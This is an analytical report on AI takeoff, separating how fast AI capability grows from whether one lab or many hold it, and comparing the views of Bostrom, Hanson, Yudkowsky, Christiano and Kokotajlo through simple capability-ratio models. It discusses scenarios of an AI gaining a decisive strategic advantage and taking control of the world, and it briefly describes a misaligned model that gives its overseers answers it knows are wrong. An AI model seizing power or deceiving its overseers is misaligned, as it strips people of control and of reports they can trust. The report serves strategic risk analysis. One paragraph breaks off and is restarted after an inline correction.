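# Fast takeoff among several labs and slow takeoff under one leader: separating the speed of AI progress from the concentration of power

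## What do takeoff speed and concentration of power mean here?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. Nobody knows whether a takeoff will happen, how long it would last, or who would control the systems at the end of it. Much of the literature on catastrophic risk depends on the last two questions, and writers often answer them together. They commonly describe either a takeoff of days or months that leaves a single developer far ahead of everyone else, or one of years or decades in which many companies and countries share the progress.

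This pairing is not logically necessary. AI could improve very rapidly while several laboratories stay nearly level, or gradually while one actor keeps a lead that its rivals never close. We need to separate speed from concentration to work out what each case would require and what dangers it would bring, but several of the standard definitions fail to do so.

### Measuring the speed of a takeoff

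The most direct measure of takeoff speed is clock time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the later debate, measures the time from roughly human-level general intelligence in a machine to "strong superintelligence", a level far above the combined intellect of humanity today. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, he calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Matthew Barnett, 2020) explains that these classes matter to Bostrom because he expected a slow takeoff to give governments time to react and developers time to test each more powerful system before the next.

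Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, instead defines takeoff speed by economic growth. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, which is closer to the world economy's current rate, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a "slow" takeoff would mean growth without precedent at world scale. Barnett notes that the test allows a third view, which he calls "no takeoff", in which output never doubles within a year.

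*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, an online discussion, uses a small calculation to show how quick a slow takeoff can be under Christiano's test. Suppose that AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is one unit, the economy first doubles within one year when AI output grows from one unit to three, raising the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, a little over 1 percent. Over those four years the total grew from about 1.01 units to 2, just short of a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. The takeoff therefore only just counts as slow, even though AI grows from about 1 percent of the world economy to three quarters of it in five years. If AI output grew much faster than threefold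 a year, the same model would give a fast takeoff.

Part of the trouble is that "slow" came to stand for "smooth". The author of 

(Correction: the unfinished paragraph above ends in a broken source marker. The next paragraph replaces it.)

Part of the trouble is that people came to use "slow" to mean "smooth". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* traces the habit to Christiano, who expected takeoff to be both later and smoother. A smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time, because useful AI systems help develop the next ones throughout. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish the two ideas in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assume that capabilities rise without large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go in, but they assume no limit on the rate of progress per year.

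Starting points also differ. Shah and colleagues cite a growth model by Tom Davidson that estimates the time from AI able to automate 20 percent of human cognitive labour, weighted by economic value, to AI able to automate nearly all of it. The median estimate is three years. Davidson's period ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. Someone could consistently expect the first to last three years and the second a few weeks, so a forecast of takeoff speed is hard to interpret unless it specifies both endpoints.

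From here on, a fast takeoff lasts about a year or less and a slow takeoff lasts several years or more, measured in calendar time from the point when AI roughly matches human researchers. Bostrom's scheme would class takeoffs of nine months and five years as moderate, but the difference is large for anyone who has to respond. Many treaties, major laws and chip factories go from proposal to operation within five years, but few do within nine months. Barnett mentions the objection that the amount of work needed to align AI systems (to make them pursue the goals their developers intend) would be a better measure than calendar time, though a harder one to apply. Calendar time is good enough here because the aim is to compare how long rivals and institutions have to act.

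### Whether one project outpaces the rest

None of these measures includes how many projects are involved. But people have also used "takeoff" to discuss locality, meaning whether one project outpaces the rest of the world or many advance together.

The double meaning goes back to a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky described a "foom" or hard takeoff, in which a single AI quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. He proposed that this would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses the improvement to make further ones. Hanson rejected this picture, and Barnett lists his view under the heading "Hansonian 'slow' takeoff". The quotation marks around "slow" are warranted, because Hanson argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double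 on a timescale of months. He denied only that one project, or a small set of projects, would outstrip everyone else. His position therefore combines very rapid growth with wide distribution, which is close to one of the two neglected cases, and readers who know only the labels will think he expected gradual change.

Christiano's essay opens by contrasting "fast takeoff", a breakthrough within a small group, with "slow takeoff", a continuous and distributed acceleration. This contrast combines speed with locality, or how concentrated the progress is. His output test covers only speed, because world output can double in a year through the work of one firm or ten thousand. Locality also comes in degrees. Barnett credits Eric Drexler, who expects AI to arrive as many specialised services, with the idea of a continuum from a whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving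 only itself.

Bostrom argued that a fast takeoff would tend to leave one winner. Evidence can support or undermine this causal claim only if we define takeoff speed and concentration of power separately. If the definition of "fast takeoff" already includes a single winner, the claim is true by definition.

### What counts as one actor

A unipolar world has one actor far ahead of all others, and a multipolar world has several of comparable strength. Which term applies depends on the kind of actor being counted. For example, one country might host the four leading AI labs, all rivals, each running a million copies of its best model. This world is unipolar if we count states, multipolar if we count labs, and has four million actors if we count running AI systems. If the government took over all four labs and merged them, the number of independent labs would fall from four to one without any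 change to the models.

Authors choose different units. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on the safety of the two arrangements, counts the artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with broadly human-level ability) that survive, regardless of who built them. Its opening thought experiment gives each new AGI a 10 percent chance of being aligned. Extending this arithmetic shows why the unit matters. Among ten AGIs with independent chances, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If the ten are copies of one model, they are probably all aligned or all misaligned, so the probability stays near 10 percent, as it would be for a single AGI.

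The number of actors also doesn't determine how they treat each other. A commenter on Barnett's list uses "multipolar takeoff" only for systems in active competition, and "collective takeoff" for several systems that advance without competing. The broader usage is more convenient here, so "multipolar" describes only the number of actors and their relative strength, whether they race, trade or fight.

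### The lead over rivals and the spread to everyone

Concentration has two time measures of its own. The leader's margin is the time the nearest rival, the second-best lab in the world, needs to reach the leader's current level. The diffusion lag is the time before a frontier capability becomes available to many actors, including those with few resources, such as a small company, a poor state or a criminal group. People tend to call both "the gap", although they concern different actors.

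The leader's margin over its nearest rival can be short while the lag before outsiders can use the same capabilities is long, or the reverse. Suppose two labs are one month apart, and both guard their models' weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained system) and sell no access to their strongest capabilities. The margin is one month, but outsiders might wait three years. Now suppose one lab leads by two years and sells access to its best model to any customer. Its rivals cannot build such a system, but anyone who pays can use it, so the lag for many of its capabilities is close to zero. A thief who copied and published the weights could shorten the lag in much the same way.

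Several actors are near parity when the margin between them is so short, compared with the time AI capability takes to double, that none can do much that its rivals cannot. Whether a margin of a given number of months counts as near parity therefore depends on the pace of progress.

### Four sources of risk

Speed and concentration matter for this subject because they may change which kind of catastrophe is most likely. An older scheme divided the dangers into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that it missed a third kind, structural risk, because it looked only at the last step before the harm: the person who misused a system or the system that failed. Their "accidents" covered any AI behaving in unintended ways. Shah and colleagues, with Dafoe among them, later divided that group according to whether the system knows that it is acting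 against its developer's intent, which gives four sources:

- Misalignment risk is harm from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. A model might give answers that satisfy its overseers although it has learned that the answers are wrong.
- Misuse risk is harm that people deliberately cause with AI, as when a hacker uses a model to attack critical infrastructure.
- Accident risk is harm from malfunction or error without hostile intent in any person or AI system. An AI that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs repair.
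- Structural risk is harm that arises from the incentives and relations among actors, even if no one intends it. AI that tracks missiles and submarines more closely could lead a nuclear-armed state to fear for its ability to retaliate, and so to escalate first in a crisis.

This report defines misuse more broadly than Shah and colleagues do. They confine the term to users who act against the developer's wishes. That limit is sensible for a company planning its own safeguards, but it leaves out a developer or government that uses its own AI against others. The omission would be serious where one actor holds most of the capability.

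Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a useful test for structural risk: would the danger remain much the same if any one person or organisation behaved differently? Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The railways worked as designed, but on one prominent and still disputed reading, their interlocking timetables forced states into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring about a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons.

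Real cases often belong under more than one heading. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but that engineers had disabled the emergency brake, partly for fear that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. The crash was an accident, but competition was part of its structural cause. Since a single catastrophe can have several sources, a claim that a given kind of takeoff "favours" one source of risk is about how much that source contributes.

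The table below sorts takeoff scenarios by speed and concentration of power. It leaves out takeoffs that last between one and several years, and leads that are too long for parity but too short for dominance. Yudkowsky's foom belongs in the upper left cell and Christiano's distributed acceleration in the lower right. No entry in Barnett's list specifically describes the lower left.

| | One actor far ahead (unipolar) | Several actors near parity (multipolar) |
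|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff: about a year or less | Fast takeoff under one leader | Fast takeoff among several labs (**under study**) |
| Slow takeoff: several years or more | Slow takeoff under one leader (**under study**) | Slow takeoff among many actors |

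## Why was a fast takeoff expected to leave one winner?

The best-known argument comes from chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom asks whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. He thinks a fast takeoff would probably produce such a project, for four reasons:

1. Rival projects pursuing the same important technology are usually months or years apart.
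2. A fast takeoff takes less time than that, so the leader finishes before the runner-up starts.
3. Having the only superintelligent AI gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The leader uses the advantage to stop its rivals. This creates a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level.

By the same reasoning, a slow takeoff leaves no single winner. It lasts many years or decades, much longer than the usual gap between rivals, so several projects go through it together. All of them become far more capable, but none gets far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. For takeoffs that last months or a few years, Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible.

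### How far behind the runner-up has been

Bostrom's evidence for the gap between rivals comes mainly from six races between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the gaps in those races are his own rough estimates.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
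| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The fusion bomb shows how much a lag depends on what counts as the same capability. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in 1953, but the 36-month lag matches its 1955 test of a bomb that drew most of its power from fusion.

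Bostrom concludes that the lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. That is true if a fast takeoff lasts hours or days, as he defines it. If a takeoff lasts a year, three of the six lags are too short for his argument, because the runner-up would have started its own takeoff long before the leader finished. Six races between the same two states are also a small sample, and in many of them spies or published information helped the follower.

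Bostrom also lists the countries that came later, which gives an example of a technology that spread slowly even though the leader was only briefly ahead. The first two countries to launch a person into space did so a month apart, and China became the third 42 years later, in 2003.

Lags have shrunk over the longer run. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, and Europeans needed about a thousand years to learn to make porcelain. Bostrom nevertheless expects lags to have a lower limit, since some projects will have better staff or better luck. A rival that has chosen an inferior method might need many months to change course even if it can watch the leader closely. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a later post in AI researcher Katja Grace's reading group on the book, a reader asked why a rival that can see the leader's code couldn't just run it.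 Another reader replied that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit the rival's computers.

Overlapping takeoffs can still leave one winner if progress accelerates. Bostrom imagines a case in which each project's takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months ahead. Each project takes nine months to reach the "crossover", after which the AI's improvement comes mainly from its own work, and three more months to reach superintelligence. The two takeoffs overlap for six months, but the leader finishes in month 12, before the runner-up reaches its own crossover in month 15, and so ends with a decisive advantage.

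### Whether a lead becomes control

In a case Bostrom discusses, the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for 49 months and did not use it to take control of the world. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated threatening or launching a first strike. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, and Stalin rejected it. It is uncertain whether force would have worked. One participant in Grace's discussion pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might not have crippled it.

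Bostrom answers that an AI might lack the motives that restrain people. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and few states would risk all their territory for a 10 percent chance of a tenfold expansion. Governments also have moral limits, internal disagreements and doubts about their own plans. An AI with an unlimited desire for resources might accept such a gamble. An advantage is therefore more likely to lead to control if the AI acts on its own than if a company or a government directs it.

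A large lead might also be easier to keep than a small one. Bostrom compares the runner-up to a racing cyclist who has dropped so far back that the riders ahead no longer shelter him from the wind. A project that is far behind may not understand the leader's latest ideas well enough to copy them. An AI would have no disgruntled employees whom competitors could hire or bribe, although Bostrom grants that someone could steal the whole system on a portable memory device.

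### Hanson's economy of brain emulations

Hanson's main example of rapid growth spread over many firms is an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", which are detailed software copies of scanned human brains that can do the same work as the original people.

Ems would speed up growth because an economy could manufacture skilled workers. Today an economy can build machines quickly, but people take decades to raise and train. A firm that wanted another engineer would buy a computer and run another copy of an em engineer. Computers would provide the labour to make more computers, so output could grow as quickly as the number of computers. Yudkowsky (2013) reports in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that Hanson's work gives a doubling time for the world economy of between a month and a year. With a doubling time of three months, output would grow sixteenfold in a year.

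This growth comes from the whole economy, in which one business makes chips, another supplies power and many others employ ems, so no single firm has to own it. The essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later summary in which Hanson expects each AI venture to be only a small part of such a world. He writes that some ventures might suffer the equivalent of a coup, but that people as a whole would do fine as long as no venture was large enough to threaten the rest.

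This early picture of shared growth differs from a fast takeoff in two ways. Hanson expects the transition to the new growth rate to take about a decade, which would give firms time to copy one another before growth reached full speed. The original model also contains no agent smarter than a human, as Yudkowsky points out. The model shows that growth can be fast without a dominant project, but not whether one would appear if AI went far beyond human ability within a year.

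### Hanson's case against a local explosion

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an exchange that began on a blog in 2008. Hanson calls Yudkowsky's foom a "local" explosion and describes it as starting from one powerful innovation by a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources. He gave a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10 percent.

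One of Hanson's tests compares an imagined company with a historical case. The company uses its tools to improve its tools and shares nothing until it is ready to dominate most industries. The computer scientist Douglas Engelbart came closer to this than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would improve one another, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, the team dispersed, and its tools had not made it radically more productive even at improving tools. Hanson argues that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

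Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the main point. Engelbart's tools helped people think, but people's brains stayed the same, so each improvement did little to speed up the next. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part.

Hanson later listed fifteen reasons in his book *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. His reasons include that, in sixty years of AI research, a system's overall architecture had made only a modest difference to its performance, and that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. Hanson also thinks brains resemble cities and economies, in which having many good details matters more than the overall plan. He holds that humans overtook other primates mainly by sharing culture, with only modest differences in their brains, and he denies that a few geniuses produce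 most research progress.

If these claims are right, improvements to AI will be numerous, small and scattered among many inventors, and no team will be able to find a decisive set of them and keep it secret. Muehlhauser considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the local explosion, but he agreed with a commenter that the works Hanson cites make a much weaker case than his bare assertions suggest.

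Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead. The gap tends to widen if resources are unequal, if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to narrow if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they need to buy from one another. Hanson thinks leaks explain why farming and industry left less inequality among competitors than the first form of life on Earth, which seems to have eliminated every alternative. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added other factors, including how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself, which he gave far more weight than Hanson did.

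Secrecy is therefore a main point of dispute. Hanson argues that a local explosion requires the leading venture to keep its key innovation secret from all the others throughout the explosion. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that a superintelligent AI could build its own highly productive economy from scratch, whatever the rest of the world did. In the comments, Hanson objects that this assumes what it should explain, since a single AI is vastly smarter than the others only after the explosion. His objection is sound for the early stages, because until the AI is clearly superhuman, the lab has to rely on its human staff and ordinary security to keep the innovation secret.

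### Why countries stay level and species do not

Yudkowsky's fullest reply, section 3.9 of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, starts with a problem for his own side. Countries that are behind often grow faster than those ahead of them. In his example, China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at about 3 percent. If knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the leading country should instead pull further and further ahead.

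He attributes this to knowledge crossing borders, which let China easily import what others had already discovered. The ancestors of humans, by contrast, moved steadily further ahead of chimpanzees, because the genetic changes that improved their brains did not spread to chimpanzees. Human societies have also diverged when they had little contact, as Europe and the Americas did before Columbus. Rapid improvement therefore leads to a growing gap only if the improvements do not spread to others.

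Yudkowsky then describes two extremes. In the local one, a few projects publish little, and their AIs differ so much in design that an improvement to one doesn't help another. One project discovers a basic advance that the others lack, and its AI improves most sharply near the end, when a lead of seven days could let it shut down every competitor. In the global one, many projects with similar AIs trade code and ideas. A developer earns more by selling an innovation to thousands of buyers than by keeping it, so few innovations stay secret, and nobody solves 90 percent of a major problem before somebody else has solved 88 percent.

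He expected something closer to the local extreme, mostly because he thought the returns from an AI improving itself would outweigh the other conditions. To illustrate, he imagines a trick that gives its discoverer superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology within five seconds. A rival would be very unlikely to find the same trick in that time, and the discoverer would have no reason to sell it for any sum, since waiting a few seconds would bring far more.

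Yudkowsky says he does not find this example plausible himself. It shows that sufficiently fast self-improvement would produce one winner under almost any conditions, but not whether nine months is fast enough. Over nine months people can leave for other labs, spies can steal code and competitors can reproduce results, so Hanson's conditions would matter again. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and Hanson had argued that AI designs would become more alike. Together these points persuaded Yudkowsky that the global outcome was "not completely unthinkable". He added that the difference might be narrow enough for policy to decide.

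### Outside help and the size of the jump

Grace found a different weakness in Bostrom's account, which concerns the period before the crossover. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is how much skilled design effort goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. The effort comes from the AI, the project's staff and the rest of the world. The crossover is when the AI's own contribution exceeds the other two combined. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover, and the first doubling after it takes 7.5 months.

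Grace observed that before the crossover most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader. If university researchers publish a better training method, it helps the runner-up as well as the leader. In Bostrom's example of a one-year takeoff, the stage before the crossover lasts nine of the twelve months, which gives a rival a long time to close a six-month gap.

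Her point needs qualifying because some of the effort comes from the project's own staff, who may keep their results to themselves. Bostrom notes that a single project can sometimes account for more of the effort than the rest of the world. The Manhattan Project, for example, brought a very large fraction of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos. The more of the relevant talent one lab employs, the less its rivals gain from progress made outside that lab.

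In a guest section of the same post, Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with an advantage still does less research than everyone else combined and can earn more by selling its technology than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world, a jump he thought conceivable but unlikely. A reader objected that a project wouldn't have to match the whole economy if it could overpower the world's armies or steal what others produced. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold jump would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing from the rest of the world.

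The figure depends heavily on the size of the team. By the same arithmetic, a project with $100 billion would need a hundredfold jump. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but he disagreed about how likely such changes were.

### Does the margin shrink when progress speeds up?

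Bostrom's conclusion that a fast takeoff favours one winner depends mainly on the assumption that the leader's lead time stays about the same when the takeoff is shorter. If lead times shrank in proportion to the takeoff, a one-month takeoff could have as many contenders as a ten-year one. The other steps in his argument concern how much advantage a lead gives and what the leader would do with it.

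Whether a lead would shrink depends on when the runner-up speeds up. Suppose two labs are six months of work apart when AI makes research ten times faster. If both speed up on the same day, perhaps because they buy the same tools, the runner-up can do those six months of work in about 18 days. But suppose each lab speeds up only when its own best model reaches a certain level. The runner-up then continues at the old pace for six months, while the leader does five years' worth of research. The runner-up is still six months behind, but the labs are now much further apart in what they can do.

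Bostrom's numerical example follows the second pattern, since each project accelerates only as its own AI improves. Hanson and Grace give reasons to expect something closer to the first, at least early on. Yudkowsky's self-improving AI that shares nothing is an extreme case of the second. The six historical races cannot show which pattern to expect, because the technology being developed did not make the research many times faster during any of them.

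## How do a leader's margin and the pace of progress set the gap between rivals?

How much a six-month lead matters depends on how much AI improves in six months. If progress is slow, two labs six months apart have systems with nearly the same abilities, but if it is very fast, the leader may be able to do things that its rival cannot attempt.

### Turning months into a capability ratio

Suppose that the leader's capability doubles every d months and that its nearest rival follows the same path m months later. If the leader started at A₀, then after t months its capability is A₀ × 2^(t/d). The rival has what the leader had m months earlier, which is A₀ × 2^((t − m)/d). Dividing the leader's capability by the rival's gives the capability ratio:

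capability ratio = 2^(m/d)

The starting level and the date cancel out, so the ratio depends only on m/d, the number of doublings in the margin. A rival one doubling behind has half the leader's capability, and a rival three doublings behind has an eighth.

Economists have long used a similar relation. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) modelled the delay between when a technique is created and when it is used in production. In their simpler model, the delay is fixed and knowledge grows exponentially, so the technology in use is always behind the best available by the same proportion. That proportion is larger when knowledge grows faster.

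The table below applies the formula to the four combinations of speed and concentration. The doubling times and margins are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real lab.

| | One actor far ahead (unipolar) | Several actors near parity (multipolar) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff: capability doubles every month | Margin of three months: ratio of 8 | Margin of one week: ratio of about 1.2 |
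| Slow takeoff: capability doubles every two years | Margin of six years: ratio of 8 | Margin of six months: ratio of about 1.2 |

Labs stay nearly level in a fast takeoff only if the leader's margin is very short, and a leader dominates in a slow takeoff only if its margin is very long. A six-month margin leaves two labs almost level if capability doubles every two years, but makes the leader 64 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every month. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, the leading company's rivals are three to nine months behind it. Those margins give capability ratios from 8 to 512 with monthly doubling, and from about 1.1 to 1.3 with doubling every two years.

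The formula also makes Bostrom's comparison between the length of a lead and the length of a takeoff more exact. Suppose capability doubles twelve times during a takeoff, multiplying it by 4,096. A rival that is behind by a quarter of the takeoff is three doublings behind, so the leader is 8 times as capable whether the takeoff lasts one year or 24. If the lead is as long as the whole takeoff, the leader finishes with 4,096 times the capability of a rival that is only starting. Bostrom's main argument relies on this case, but a much shorter lead could still leave the rivals far apart.

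The practical meaning of a ratio of 8 depends on how we measure capability. If capability is the amount of research that a lab's AI systems do in a day, the rival needs eight days to match one day of the leader's work. If capability is the length of the longest task that a system can complete, the leader's systems might do jobs that take a person a full working day while the rival's fail at anything longer than an hour. The rival could make up for the first kind of gap by working longer or buying more computers, but it might have no way to make up for the second.

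### Leads counted in ideas and leads counted in years

The formula treats the margin as fixed, but the margin may change as research speeds up. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo overlooked one reason for this in 2019, when he argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a "soft" takeoff, meaning a transition like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

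He began by claiming that, since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of about 30 years would have been enough to take over the world. His evidence was mostly military. A few warships or aircraft of a new type could often have defeated whole fleets of the type used some decades before. He reasoned that if progress became 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead would shrink to between 3 and 0.3 years. Technology companies often have leads of that length. He thought a project that kept its discoveries secret might hold one for a few years, because he did not expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much as research.

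In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), where DSA means decisive strategic advantage, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. He still believed that the necessary lead would shrink, but he had misjudged how hard a lead is to keep because he had confused two ways of measuring a lead.

He explains the difference with a simple model in which projects discover ideas. A project can publish an idea, which gives everyone access to it, or hoard it. The more ideas a project has access to, the faster it finds new ones. We can measure the leader's advantage by how many more ideas it has than the runner-up, or by how long the runner-up will take to match the leader's current total.

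If every project shares nothing, the leader gets further ahead in ideas while its lead in time stays fixed. The formula 2^(m/d), with a constant m, describes this case. The same thing happens when two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car is always three seconds behind.

Kokotajlo thought it more realistic that only some of the leader's progress would come from its own work. He supposed that it discovers 10 percent of its new ideas and gets the rest from public research. This is like a strong wind pushing both cars and supplying 90 percent of the leading car's acceleration. The distance between them grows only slightly, but at the higher speed the second car covers it in much less time.

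Suppose, for example, that the leader has kept secret 90 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 30 ideas a year, it reaches the leader's present level in three years. If research becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 300 ideas a year and needs only 0.3 years. To keep a three-year lead at the new pace, the leader would have to be 900 ideas ahead. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas are public, it finds only about 30 a year for itself, and the rival finds nearly as many of its own, so the leader stays about 90 ahead.

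The capability ratio also shrinks. In this model, research speeds up because projects have more ideas to work with, so a tenfold faster pace implies roughly ten times as many ideas. If capability is proportional to the number of ideas, a leader with 190 ideas has 1.9 times the capability of a rival with 100. When the rival has 1,000 ideas and the leader 1,090, the ratio is only 1.09.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century. One reader replied that a soft takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage, so Kokotajlo's central claim survived. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but thought the correction made this unlikely to the extent that many projects shared the progress.

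Kokotajlo's argument depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from outside, which is also the weakness Grace found in Bostrom's account. He guessed that a single corporation would probably get far enough ahead if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Neither this figure nor the 10 percent in his example comes from data, but they show that we need to know how much the leading labs share, as well as how many months apart they are.

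### When growth keeps accelerating

In the formula above, every doubling takes the same time. Growth could instead be superexponential, with each doubling shorter than the one before. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason this could happen. Once AI systems can do AI research, a lab could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If those researchers improve the software they run on, each improvement could speed up the next without any new chip factories.

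A simple curve with this property is

A(t) = 1/(T − t)

where A(t) is the leader's capability and T is a date at which the formula would give infinite capability. Real progress would have to leave the curve before T, so the curve can describe only the period of acceleration. Capability doubles each time the remaining time halves. A year before T, the next doubling takes six months and the one after it takes three.

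A rival that follows the same curve with a delay of m has a capability of 1/(T − t + m). Dividing gives

capability ratio = (T − t + m)/(T − t) = 1 + m/(T − t)

The ratio therefore rises as T approaches, even if the margin never changes. With a margin of three months, it grows as follows:

| Time left before T | Capability ratio |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.25 |
| Three months | 2 |
| One month | 4 |
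| One week | 14 |

Two labs could look almost equal for years and then move far apart within weeks, even if neither made a special discovery or a mistake. The rival would have to cut its delay from three months to about a week to keep the ratio at 1.25 until a month before T. Labs stay near parity on such a curve only if their margin shrinks about as fast as the time remaining before T.

For any pattern of growth, the ratio between the leader and its rival depends on how many doublings the leader has completed since it was at the rival's present level. A month before T, a leader with a three-month margin is ahead by a factor of 4, because it went through only two doublings in the previous three months. The next doubling takes about two weeks, and using that doubling time in the simpler formula, 2^(m/d), would overstate the ratio as 64.

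The gap also closes if the leader reaches a limit. Suppose both labs' progress stops at the level the curve reaches a week before T. When the leader gets there, it has 14 times its rival's capability, but the rival catches up three months later. Whether the temporary gap matters depends on what the leader can do in those three months.

### Does copying speed up as much as research?

Clarke and Martin (2021) describe two extremes for a world where AI makes technological progress 100 times faster, in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* and the notes they posted with it. If nothing else speeds up, a one-year lead is equivalent to a 100-year lead today, and any project that gets a year ahead might be able to dominate. If the whole economy and society speed up equally, getting one year ahead is as hard as getting 100 years ahead today, so a single winner is no more likely than it is now.

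In the formula, research speed changes the doubling time d, and how fast rivals copy and catch up changes the margin m. The next table starts with the slow near-parity case, in which capability doubles every two years and the rival is six months behind. It then shows the same case with research 24 times faster, so that capability doubles every month.

| How much faster the rival catches up | New margin | Capability ratio |
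|---|---|---|
| 24 times | About one week | 1.2 |
| 8 times | About three weeks | 1.7 |
| Twice | Three months | 8 |
| No faster | Six months | 64 |

Clarke and Martin expect an outcome between their extremes. They think AI development will speed up more than the sharing of improvements, because sharing depends on people and institutions that technology cannot accelerate as easily. A faster takeoff would then make a single winner more likely, though they call the size of this increase highly uncertain.

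A second model by Nelson and Phelps shows that a follower can be fewer months behind a leader and still be at a greater disadvantage. In this model, the technology in use catches up with the best available technology at a rate proportional to the distance between them. In the long run, the gap as a fraction of the technology in use equals the growth rate of knowledge divided by the rate of catching up. If knowledge grows at 10 percent a year and the rate of catching up is 20 percent a year, the best technology settles at 1.5 times the level in use, a delay of about four years. If research becomes ten times faster and the rate of catching up stays the same, the delay falls to less than two years, but the ratio rises to 6. If both become ten times faster, the ratio stays at 1.5 and the delay falls to about five months. The follower in this model only adopts what others discover, so a rival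 lab with good researchers of its own would be less far behind than these figures imply.

Some evidence suggests that copying does get faster. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average time between a product's launch and the entry of competitors fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967 to 1986. They attribute the change mainly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms. This roughly tenfold acceleration took most of a century. A competitor that enters a market may still be well behind the leader, so the study doesn't show how fast rivals caught up.

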